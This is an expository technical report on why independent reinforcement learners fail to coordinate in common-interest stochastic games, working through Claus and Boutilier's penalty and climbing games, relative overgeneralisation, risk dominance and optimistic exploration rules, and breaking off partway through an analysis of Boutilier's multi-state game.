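# Common-interest stochastic games: why reinforcement learners fail to coordinate, and the methods that address it

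## The game, the learners and what counts as success

A common-interest stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, or agents, who act repeatedly in a changing environment and all receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. The model belongs to both game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953.

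Such games arise in engineering wherever several controllers share one job. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) describes a surface with an array of tiny air valves that together steer a small object. An overhead camera sends the object's position to each valve's control unit, which learns from that position and its own past actions and ignores the other units.

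A common-interest stochastic game can be hard to learn even though all agents share the same reward. The agents can settle on joint behaviour that earns far less than the best available, and stay there because no agent can increase the reward by changing only its own behaviour.

### The model

A stochastic game consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function $P$, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At every step, all agents see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, which form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each agent then receives its reward, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. In the common-interest case, all agents share one reward function $R(s,a)$. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated matrix game,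 and one with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and may randomise. The policies of all the agents make up a joint policy $\pi$, whose value from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

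With discount factor $\gamma$, a constant reward of $r$ per step is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, or $10r$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Some papers, including *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003), use the long-run average reward instead. That paper considers only games in which every state remains reachable from every other under any fixed deterministic policy. Without that restriction, an early exploratory mistake could permanently lower the average reward a learner can achieve, so no learner could guarantee a good average.

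Terminology varies. Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, calls the model a multiagent Markov decision process. Yongacoglu and colleagues call it a stochastic team and use "common interest game" for a wider class, in which some joint policies are best for every agent from every state and all other joint policies are strictly worse for every agent. Agents in that wider class need not receive equal rewards. For example, if one agent always receives twice its partner's reward, the two agree on which joint policies are best but are not a team. This report follows Brafman and Tennenholtz in using "common-interest" in the narrow sense of identical rewards. Agents fully observe the state unless stated otherwise, but whether they also see one another's actions depends on the method.

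### One controller in place of many

Suppose a single controller chose the actions of all the agents. It would face an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions of the game, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call the induced process. Its optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big].$$

Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the equation has exactly one solution. A controller attains this optimal value by picking a maximising joint action in every state. Randomising cannot improve on it, because an average over the values of joint actions cannot exceed the highest of them, so there is always an optimal deterministic joint policy. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán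 (2026) states that in games the controller's optimal value equals the highest value that any joint policy can reach. A deterministic joint policy can also be split into one policy per agent, so agents who act separately can in principle do as well as the controller.

The difficulty is that each agent must choose its part of the joint action separately. Garrido-Merchán points out that the reduction to one controller preserves the optimal value but leaves open how the agents should make these choices. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a game with two actions per agent, in which matching choices earn a reward of 10 and mismatched choices earn nothing. A single controller picks either match and gets 10. Two agents who know the rewards perfectly, but flip separate coins to decide which match to aim for, average 5. A convention,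 or a rule shared in advance for breaking such ties, would raise the average to 10.

A central controller that learns from a table needs an entry for every joint action in every state, so the table becomes very large when there are many agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. The controller also needs a line of communication to every agent. The designers of the air-valve surface rejected central control for both reasons.

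### How bad an equilibrium can be

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when no agent can raise its value by changing its own part alone. In other words, each agent's policy is a best reply to the rest. With a shared reward every optimal joint policy is an equilibrium, since a profitable change by one agent would produce a joint policy better than the best. The converse fails. Yongacoglu and colleagues show how badly with a family of two-action games, one of which, rewritten in rewards, looks like this:

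| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −5 | −6 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −6 | 5 |

If both agents play 1, either one would lose a point by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Both playing 2 is the optimal equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth $-5/0.1 = -50$ and the second $5/0.1 = 50$, a gap of 100. Replacing 5 by any positive number $x$, and −6 by $-(x+1)$, gives a gap of $2x/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases. Proving that an algorithm reaches an equilibrium, without specifying which one, therefore doesn't guarantee the agents a useful minimum reward.

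The game has a third, randomised equilibrium. If the partner plays 1 with probability $p$, then playing 1 yields $-6 + p$ on average and playing 2 yields $5 - 11p$. These are equal at $p = 11/12$, and when both agents randomise at that rate they earn about −5.08 per step, slightly less than in the bad deterministic equilibrium. An agent should therefore play 1 only if it is more than eleven-twelfths sure that its partner will. If the partner tries both actions equally often, playing 2 yields −0.5 on average and playing 1 yields −5.5, so exploration in this game tends to lead learners towards the good outcome. The payoff gap between the good and bad equilibria measures how much learners can lose even when they are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. It doesn't measure how often they reach the bad one, which happens far more in the climbing game.

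Even agents who know the payoffs can fail to coordinate. If agent 1 plays action 1 while agent 2 plays action 2, each agent's best reply is to switch. If both switch at once, they mismatch again, and this can repeat forever.

### Q-learning and exploration

Most of the methods for these games build on Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single agent that knows neither $P$ nor $R$. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes the update

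$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence in the square bracket. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best next value is 3, then the evidence is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$ and the new estimate is $2 + 0.1 \times (3.7 - 2) = 2.17$.

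In a finite Markov decision process, the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at the right rate. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the agent can overcome any wrong starting estimate, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that noise averages out. Any method of exploration that meets the first condition works, including choosing actions at random forever.

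Choosing actions at random earns poor rewards, however, so practical learners favour actions with high estimated values. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Under Boltzmann exploration, it picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$. Lowering the temperature $T$ shifts the choice from nearly uniform to nearly greedy.

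Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, name the property that lets behaviour, as well as estimates, become optimal "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The agent must try every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices must become greedy in the limit. Both requirements are met by $\varepsilon = c/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ is between 0 and 1. The exploration rate falls to zero, but the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ diverges, so the agent still explores infinitely often. For Boltzmann exploration, the temperature must fall roughly as $1/\log n(s)$. A constant $\varepsilon$ or temperature is not GLIE, but it keeps the agent able to adapt, an ability that a learner gradually loses as its exploration fades.

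### Why partners upset the proof

Now let several agents run Q-learning at once, each on its own actions. If the others kept their policies fixed, agent $i$ would again face a Markov decision process, with an average over the partners' choices in place of the true reward:

$$R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies; the transition probabilities average in the same way. But the other agents are learning too, and as $\pi_{-i}$ changes, so do the quantities that agent $i$ is trying to estimate. In the two-action game above, those quantities in a single play are $-6+p$ and $5-11p$, and $p$ changes whenever the partner revises its estimates. The environment is then non-stationary, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. Garrido-Merchán adds that, in practice,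 stored experience becomes outdated because it came from a joint policy that the agents no longer follow.

Partners' exploration makes an agent's rewards harder to interpret even when the partners' learned policies are not changing. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate that if each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For ten agents that each explore 10 per cent of the time, this probability is 65 per cent, so most of the rewards an agent receives are affected by at least one agent's exploration. An agent that receives an unexpectedly low reward cannot tell whether a partner has changed its policy, a partner was exploring, or the game itself is random.

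A single agent can learn which action would be best without exploration, even while it explores. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which the better of two actions depends on how much the agent explores. Without exploration the first action is better, 75.8 to 74.9, but when half of all steps are exploratory the second is better, 58.8 to 58.6. Q-learning still favors the first action, because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. This doesn't correct for a partner's exploration, which changes the rewards and transitions the agent learns from.

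GLIE exploration partly addresses non-stationarity. If every agent's exploration fades and the policies settle, each agent eventually faces a nearly stationary problem. But the estimates formed in the noisy early period may already have determined which policies the agents settle on.

### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners, and most later work is organised around this distinction. An independent learner updates the values of its own actions from its own rewards, as if no other agents existed. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and learns a value for each joint action. To choose its own action, it must also predict what the others will do. In Claus and Boutilier's version, it counts how often each partner has played each action and treats those frequencies as probabilities. It then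 uses these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the joint-action values for each of its own actions.

Storing the additional information takes far more memory. With seven agents and six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 values per state for all the independent learners together, compared with $6^7 = 279{,}936$ in a table of joint actions. The information may also help less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier ran both types of learner, with Boltzmann exploration, on the game that pays 10 for a match. Over 100 trials both learned to coordinate, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat quicker. This is because a joint-action learner averages over its forecast of the others' actions, which gives each of its own actions much the same value that an independent learner estimates directly. Seeing the others' actions helps a great deal only if the agent's rule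 for choosing uses them for more than this average.

### Grades of guarantee

Proofs about these methods differ in the outcome they guarantee. Many establish only the weaker guarantee, convergence to some equilibrium. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove convergence to approximate equilibria for agents that respond only to the payoffs they observe. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) lists a series of convergence results for agents that repeatedly move towards a best reply, and treats selecting a good equilibrium as a further difficulty. The stronger guarantee is an optimal equilibrium, and the 100-point gap shows how far apart the two outcomes can be.

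Proofs also differ in whether they limit how long learning takes. A guarantee in the limit sets no such bound. It may mean that play settles on an optimal joint policy with probability one, or only that at any sufficiently late moment the agents are very likely to be using one. A polynomial-time guarantee does set a bound. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition, the designer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a failure probability $\delta$ and a fractional loss $\eta$ (they write $\gamma$, which here denotes the discount factor). After some number of steps $T$, the average reward received must be at least $(1-\eta)(v - 2\varepsilon)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $v$ is the optimal average. $T$ may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $1/\eta$, the size of the game's description and the mixing time, which is how long an optimal policy takes to come within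 $\varepsilon$ of its long-run average even when the agents know the game. The average includes rewards earned while learning, so losses from exploration count against it. A game written out as a table has an entry for every joint action, so its size, and with it a polynomial bound on $T$, can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

The last difference is in what the agents observe. Game theorists call monitoring perfect when each agent sees the others' actions and imperfect when it sees only its own action and payoff. A guarantee under imperfect monitoring covers more situations, but it may depend on other assumptions. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents do not see one another's actions, but they know that their interests coincide, how many of them there are and the largest possible reward, and they all run the same algorithm. The agents of Yongacoglu and colleagues do not need to know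 that others exist, but they must revise their policies on the same schedule.

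## Q-learners in the penalty and climbing games

Claus and Boutilier studied coordination in repeated matrix games, where there is no next state to value. Q-learning then reduces to

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)],$$

so each estimate is a running average of the rewards that followed the action. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature, and the main comparisons average over 100 trials.

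In the game that pays 10 for a match, agents that always chose at random would learn a value of 5 for both actions and so have no reason to prefer either. Boltzmann exploration breaks the tie because once chance makes one action look slightly better to one agent, that agent plays it more often, which makes the matching action more valuable to its partner. The independent learners settled on each of the two matches in about half of the trials. The joint-action learners had a small advantage because the gaps between their value estimates were larger, so Boltzmann exploration chose the better action slightly more often.

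### The penalty game

Adding a third action makes coordination much harder. In the penalty game, $k$ is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | k | 0 | 10 |

The game has two optimal equilibria, each worth 10, in which both agents play action 1 or both play action 3. Both playing action 2 is also an equilibrium, but it is worth only 2.

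Early in learning, the temperature is high, so each agent's partner plays almost at random. Actions 1 and 3 then earn $(10+k)/3$ on average and action 2 earns $2/3$, so actions 1 and 3 look better only if $k$ is above −8. At $k=-100$, they average −30. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to −100 and found that joint-action learners reached an optimal equilibrium less often as the penalty grew. Independent learners showed the same general pattern.

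They considered convergence to the poor equilibrium virtually certain at $k=-100$, but the outcome depends on how fast exploration fades. When Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learners at that penalty, changing only the temperature schedule moved the share of trials that reached an optimal equilibrium between 0 and 97 per cent. This is probably because the penalty also gives each agent a stronger incentive to match the other's action. If one agent plays action 1 slightly more often than action 3, action 1 is worth more to the other agent than action 3 by $10-k=110$ times the difference between the two probabilities, which gives the other agent a strong reason to favour action 1 over action 3 as well. This shared preference can grow before the agents give up on both actions if the temperature falls slowly, but if it falls quickly they settle on action 2 first.

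### The climbing game

The climbing game has a single optimal equilibrium, worth 11:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The only other deterministic equilibrium is for both agents to play action 2, which is worth 7. Agent 1 can improve on the outcome worth 5 by switching alone to action 2, although *QSIM* (2026), which still uses the game as a test, describes that outcome as a local optimum.

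Claus and Boutilier followed their learners over 2,500 rounds. The agents almost always began by settling on action 3, which earned them 5. Agent 1 then found that action 2 earned 6 against a partner playing 3. After agent 1 switched, agent 2 found that playing 2 as well raised the reward to 7, and the agents stayed there. They cannot climb further one agent at a time, because an agent that moves alone to action 1 brings both of them −30.

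Even the climb from 5 to 7 is slow. Suppose agent 2 mostly plays 3 and splits its exploration evenly between its other two actions. Agent 1 does better with action 2 than with action 3 only if agent 2 explores less than 8 per cent of the time, since otherwise the occasional −30 outweighs the extra point. Agent 2 gains by switching to action 2 only if agent 1 plays 2 rather than 3 more than five-sixths of the time. A joint-action learner that counts all of its partner's past actions takes a long time to reach such a high estimate. If agent 1 has played 3 for 200 rounds, it must then play 2 for more than 1,000 rounds before agent 2 switches. Claus and Boutilier reported that basing beliefs on a window of recent play helped considerably in their first experiments.

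Researchers have since used both games to test deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the tables. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes them, with five values of $k$ between 0 and −100. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two kinds of policy-learning agents settled on action 3 in a version of the climbing game, over 50 runs each. Giving the learners a shared value estimate during training did not help.

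### A guarantee of some equilibrium

Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem that covers both types of learner. After enough rounds, the agents are almost certain to be playing a deterministic equilibrium. More exactly, let $E_t$ be the probability that they play one in round $t$. For any $\delta, \varepsilon > 0$ there is a time $T$ such that, for all $t > T$,

$$\Pr(|E_t - 1| < \varepsilon) > 1-\delta.$$

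The step sizes must shrink as in ordinary Q-learning, and exploration must be greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE). Each agent must also give every action a positive probability at every step, which prevents the agents from exploring in a fixed pattern that keeps their choices correlated.

The paper gives an informal argument for the theorem but no full proof. Agents generally need many exploratory moves close together to leave an equilibrium, and this happens less often as exploration decreases. Outside equilibrium, at least one agent can gain by switching actions, and continued exploration eventually reveals the gain. Because the agents share the reward, each such switch raises it for all of them. A sequence of these switches therefore cannot loop, and in a finite game it must end at an equilibrium.

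By this argument, agents in the climbing game move from a payoff of 5 to 6 to 7 and stay there. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the equilibria with payoffs 7 and 11, and it doesn't bound $T$. Claus and Boutilier doubted its practical value in complicated games. Each switch depends on exploration, which becomes rarer over time, and the shrinking step size makes early estimates harder to correct.

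### How averaging hides the best action

Against a uniformly random partner, agent 1's three actions in the climbing game are worth

$$\frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33, \qquad \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67, \qquad \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67.$$

Agent 1's part of the optimal joint action therefore looks like the worst of its three actions. Agent 2's actions are worth −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also prefers action 3.

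Suppose agent 2 plays action 1 with probability $p$ and its other two actions equally often. For agent 1, action 1 is then worth $11p - 15(1-p)$ and action 3 is worth $2.5(1-p)$, so action 1 is better than action 3 only if $p$ exceeds $17.5/28.5$, or about 61 per cent. The corresponding threshold for agent 2 is about 65 per cent, so neither agent has a reason to favour action 1 until the other already plays it well over half the time.

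This error is called relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better against arbitrary partner actions. Its example has no penalties, and the payoff rows are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). The row averages are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33, so averaging leads both agents to the equilibrium worth 7 rather than the one worth 10. Action 3 has the highest average because it also earns 6 when the partner plays action 2, whereas action 1 earns nothing unless the partner also plays action 1.

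When each agent has only two actions, a random partner cannot mislead both agents in this way. Let the reward be $x$ when both play 1, $y$ when both play 2, $m$ when only agent 1 plays 1, and $n$ when only agent 2 does, with $x > y$. Against a uniformly random partner, agent 1 fails to favour action 1 only if $n + y \ge x + m$, and agent 2 only if $m + y \ge x + n$. Adding the two inequalities gives $y \ge x$, which contradicts $x > y$, so at least one agent must favour action 1, its part of the better equilibrium.

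The other agent may still favor the wrong action. If $x=10$, $y=8$, $m=-10$ and $n=0$, agent 1's averages are 0 for action 1 and 4 for action 2. But agent 2's are 5 and −1, so agent 2 moves to action 1. Agent 1 then earns 10 by switching to action 1 and 0 by staying with action 2. A random partner can therefore turn both agents away from the best equilibrium only if there is a third action, although lopsided starting beliefs or an unlucky run of early rewards can still lead to the bad equilibrium in a two-action game.

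Relative overgeneralisation can occur when one agent has three actions and the other has two, although Wei and Luke write that each agent needs at least three. An example is the game with rows 10, 0, −30 and −20, 5, 0, where agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. Averaged over the other agent's actions, agent 1's actions yield −6.67 and −5, and agent 2's yield −5, 2.5 and −15. Both agents therefore favour the equilibrium worth 5 over the one worth 10.

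### Whether risk dominance explains the failure

A common explanation of these failures uses Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance. In a two-action game with two competing equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the losses that the two agents would suffer by deviating alone. If the game is symmetric, its action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán states that independent learners who explore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions, and identifies this with relative overgeneralisation. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the penalty and climbing games to a stag hunt, where hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if both hunters try.

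In their stag hunt, each agent receives 4 if both choose stag and 2 if both choose the safe action. If they choose differently, the one who chose stag gets 0 and the other gets 3. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag earns 2 on average and the safe action earns 2.5, so both agents move away from the better equilibrium. This can happen because the agents receive different rewards when their choices differ. The two-action proof shows that it cannot happen when they share a reward.

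In every two-action game with a shared reward, the better equilibrium is risk-dominant. The losses from deviating are $x-m$ and $x-n$ at the better equilibrium, and $y-m$ and $y-n$ at the worse one, so the better equilibrium has the larger product because $x>y$. This includes the game about which Garrido-Merchán makes the claim, where the reward is 0 or $K$ for a match and $-P$ for a mismatch. The product in that game is $(K+P)^2$ at the better equilibrium and $P^2$ at the worse one.

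Pairwise comparisons of equilibria in the three-action games also count against the risk-dominance explanation. In the climbing game, either agent loses 41 points by deviating from the equilibrium worth 11 and 37 by deviating from the one worth 7, so the optimum risk-dominates, with a product of losses of 1,681 against 1,369. In the penalty game, both playing 1 risk-dominates both playing 2 by 100 to 4, whatever the value of $k$. The learners go wrong because they average payoffs over a third action that the pairwise comparison leaves out. Exploration does favour actions that are safe when a partner errs, but risk dominance does not measure that kind of safety in these games.

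Garrido-Merchán's own demonstration applies log-linear learning to another stag hunt with unequal rewards. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, choosing with Boltzmann probabilities based on what each action would earn against the others' current choices. In a game with a shared reward, this rule favours the optimum because the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is its reward and $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the agents would play the climbing game's best joint action about 55 times as often as the one worth 7. A Q-learner behaves differently because it values each action by its average reward over many partner choices, including exploratory ones.

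### Five causes of failure

Matignon and colleagues distinguish five causes of failed coordination among independent learners, and allow that there may be more. One, which they call the Pareto-selection problem, is that a game can have several incompatible optima. In the penalty game, agents that aim for different optimal equilibria receive $k$. The problem would disappear if $k$ were 10, because any mixture of actions 1 and 3 would then be optimal, or if the agents followed a convention. The climbing game has only one optimum but was no easier for plain Q-learning, which found the optimum in just 16 per cent of Matignon and colleagues' trials.

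Another cause of coordination failure is non-stationarity, meaning that an action's value changes as partners learn. In the climbing game, agent 2's action 2 earns 0 while agent 1 plays action 3, but 7 once agent 1 switches to action 2. Agent 2's estimate from the earlier period is then too low, so agent 2 is less likely to choose action 2.

Random rewards make it harder for a learner to tell when its partner has changed actions. In one variant of the climbing game, agents that both play action 2 receive one of two equally likely rewards that average 7, so the reward for action 2 can change even when the partner's action does not.

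Partners' exploration also adds noise. If two agents each explore 10 per cent of the time, the formula $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one is exploring, and a single exploratory move can sharply lower a partner's estimate of a good action. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that action 1 is worth 11 in the climbing game, and its partner tries action 2 while exploring. With a step size of 0.1, the resulting reward of −30 cuts the estimate to 6.9. Agents that react too quickly to such accidents can abandon a good joint policy, and their reactions then disturb their partners.

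The remaining cause is the shadowed equilibrium. In Matignon and colleagues' definition, a joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff from one agent deviating alone is lower at the equilibrium than at that policy. In the climbing game, a lone deviation from either equilibrium can bring −30, while a lone deviation from both agents playing 3 brings 0 at worst. Both playing 3 therefore shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

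This definition compares worst cases, while relative overgeneralisation compares averages, so shadowing can occur without relative overgeneralisation, and vice versa. In the penalty game with $k=-5$, both playing 2 shadows the optimal equilibria, yet actions 1 and 3 still have a higher average payoff than action 2 against a random partner, 1.67 to 0.67. In Wei and Luke's example without penalties, the averages favour the bad equilibrium, but the lowest payoff when one agent deviates alone is 0 from either equilibrium, so there is no shadowing in the formal sense. The averages better predict the behaviour of a learner that averages its rewards.

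Fulda and Ventura's earlier paper, *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, identifies three causes of coordination failure: agents that fail to learn a best reply, several optima to choose between, and "action shadowing". Action shadowing occurs when the action that looks best to an agent is not part of any optimal joint action. In the climbing game, for example, an agent that prefers action 3 can never earn more than 6. Fulda and Ventura prove that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally if all three problems are absent. Designers can therefore aim to remove these problems, but a system that still has one of them may succeed. Q-learners succeed in the match game, for example, although it has two optima.

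### Optimistic exploration

A joint-action learner stuck in a poor equilibrium may already have a value for a better one in its table, which covers every joint action it has tried. Claus and Boutilier point out that an agent could then gain by deliberately playing its part of the better equilibrium until its partner follows. Suppose both agents in the penalty game have played action 2 for 100 rounds and one switches to action 1. A partner that has learned the payoffs and responds to the observed frequencies will follow after 21 rounds. The agents lose 2 points a round until then, and recover the loss in about five rounds at 10.

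In the climbing game, the same tactic loses a great deal of reward. If agent 2 switches to action 1 after 100 rounds with a payoff of 7, the agents first receive −30 for 24 rounds. Agent 1 then switches to action 3, and they receive 0 for another 249 rounds before it moves to action 1. At a gain of 4 points a round, the agents need roughly 660 more rounds to recover the lost reward.

Calculating when such a sacrifice pays is generally intractable, so Claus and Boutilier proposed three simpler rules for choosing actions. Each uses the highest value an action could have if the partners matched it perfectly:

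$$\text{MaxQ}(a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Optimistic Boltzmann exploration uses MaxQ in place of the expected value of an action. The weighted version multiplies MaxQ by the agent's estimated probability that its partners will choose the matching actions. The combined rule uses $\rho\,\text{MaxQ}(a_i) + (1-\rho)\,\text{EV}(a_i)$, where EV is the expected value under the agent's beliefs and $\rho$ sets the degree of optimism. The experiments used $\rho = 0.5$.

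In the penalty game with $k=-10$, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes reached an equilibrium with a reward of 10 and sometimes the one with a reward of 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because actions 1 and 3 both have a MaxQ of 10 whatever the partner does. The agents therefore keep choosing between them independently, and the rewards of 10 for matching and −10 for mismatching cancel out. The weighted rule led to an optimal equilibrium every time, because an agent that sees its partner favouring action 1 will favour it too. The combined rule was equally successful and earned more reward during learning.

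A penalty of −10 is a mild test, however. If an agent believes that its partner is choosing at random, the expected value of action 2 is only slightly higher than that of actions 1 and 3, at 0.67 against 0. The combined rule scores actions 1 and 3 at 5 and action 2 at 1.33. At $k=-100$ the scores are −10 and 1.33, so the agent would start by avoiding the optimal equilibria unless $\rho$ were larger. The scores are equal at $k=-32$. The weighted rule's starting scores do not depend on $k$, but the rule can still mislead an agent in the climbing game. If agent 2 has played 3 more than 2.2 times as often as 1, agent 1 scores action 3 above action 1, even though action 3 can earn at most 5 and action 1 can earn 11.

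Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary and drew few formal conclusions from them. All three rules need a table of joint-action values, which independent learners do not have, and Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done to steer such learners towards the optimum.

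## Boutilier's game with several states

In a game with several states, a Q-learner's estimate for an action includes the estimated value of later states. Wei and Luke point out that coordination failures can therefore affect this estimate through later values as well as through immediate rewards. A good action in one state may look bad only because the agents fail to coordinate in the next.

Games with several states can also involve what Wei and Luke call deception, where a high immediate reward leads to states with poor prospects. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) use a chain of five states as a test in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If both agents choose action $a$, they move one state along the chain, but they receive no reward until the fifth state, where choosing $a$ together gives them 10. If both choose $b$, they receive 2 immediately and return to the first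 state. If their choices differ, they receive nothing and stay where they are. Agents that choose at random match on $a$ as often as on $b$, so only one attempt in 16 gets from the first state to the fifth without returning to the start.

### One risky branch and one safe one

Craig Boutilier devised a smaller game that isolates the effect of a later coordination problem on an earlier choice. In the start state, only agent 1's action matters. If it opts in by playing $a$, the agents move to a matching state, where they receive a high reward if they choose the same action and a penalty $k$ if they don't. If agent 1 opts out by playing $b$, they receive a smaller reward whatever they do next.

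The rewards differ between papers. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use 10 for a match, −10 for a mismatch and 6 for opting out, and return the agents to the start after each round. Matignon and colleagues set the reward for opting out at 7, vary $k$ and end each round when the agents receive a reward. They also test a version in which opting out gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The calculations below use 10 for a match and 6 for opting out, and leave $k$ free.

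Let $p$ be the probability that the agents match. Opting in then earns $10p + k(1-p)$ on average. For a high reward $H$ and a safe reward $L$, it beats opting out only if

$$pH + (1-p)k > L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L-k}{H-k}.$$

Discounting within a round doesn't change this threshold, because both branches take the same number of moves to reach a reward. With no penalty ($k=0$), agent 1 should opt in if the chance of matching is above $6/10$, or 60 per cent. At $k=-10$ the threshold is 80 per cent, and at $k=-100$ it is $106/110$, or about 96 per cent. If the safe reward were 7 instead of 6, the thresholds at $k=0$ and $k=-100$ would be 70 and 97 per cent.

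Two agents that choose at random in the matching state match half the time, which is not often enough for opting in to be the better choice in any of these cases. Even with no penalty, opting in then earns only 5 on average.

The threshold also explains a result about unreliable actions. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier gave each agent's action a fixed probability $q$ of having the opposite action's effect. Agents that always agree on an action then match with probability $(1-q)^2 + q^2$, since two reversals cancel out. At $q=0.05$ this is 90.5 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold for a penalty of −10. It falls to 80 per cent at $q \approx 0.113$, close to the value of about 0.11 at which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report that the two branches are worth roughly the same.

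### How a later mismatch spoils an earlier move

Written as a single matrix, with one row for each of agent 1's plans, the game resembles the three-action games:

| | Agent 2 would play a | Agent 2 would play b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 opts in, then plays a | 10 | k |
| Agent 1 opts in, then plays b | k | 10 |
| Agent 1 opts out | 6 | 6 |

Taken alone, the matching state has only two actions per agent, and neither agent has a reason to prefer the wrong one when its partner acts randomly. Leaving before that state is the third, safer choice. A Q-learner values opting in by its estimate of the best action in the matching state rather than by comparing whole plans, so a penalty there has to propagate back to the starting state.

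This can undo successful learning. Suppose, for example, that $k=-100$, the step size is 0.1, there is no discounting, and both agents have learned to opt in and play $a$. Agent 1's value estimates are 10 for opting in and 6 for opting out, and in the matching state they are 10 for $a$ and −100 for $b$. Agent 2 then tries $b$ once while exploring. The penalty lowers agent 1's estimate for $a$ in the matching state from 10 to −1, but its estimate for opting in is still 10.

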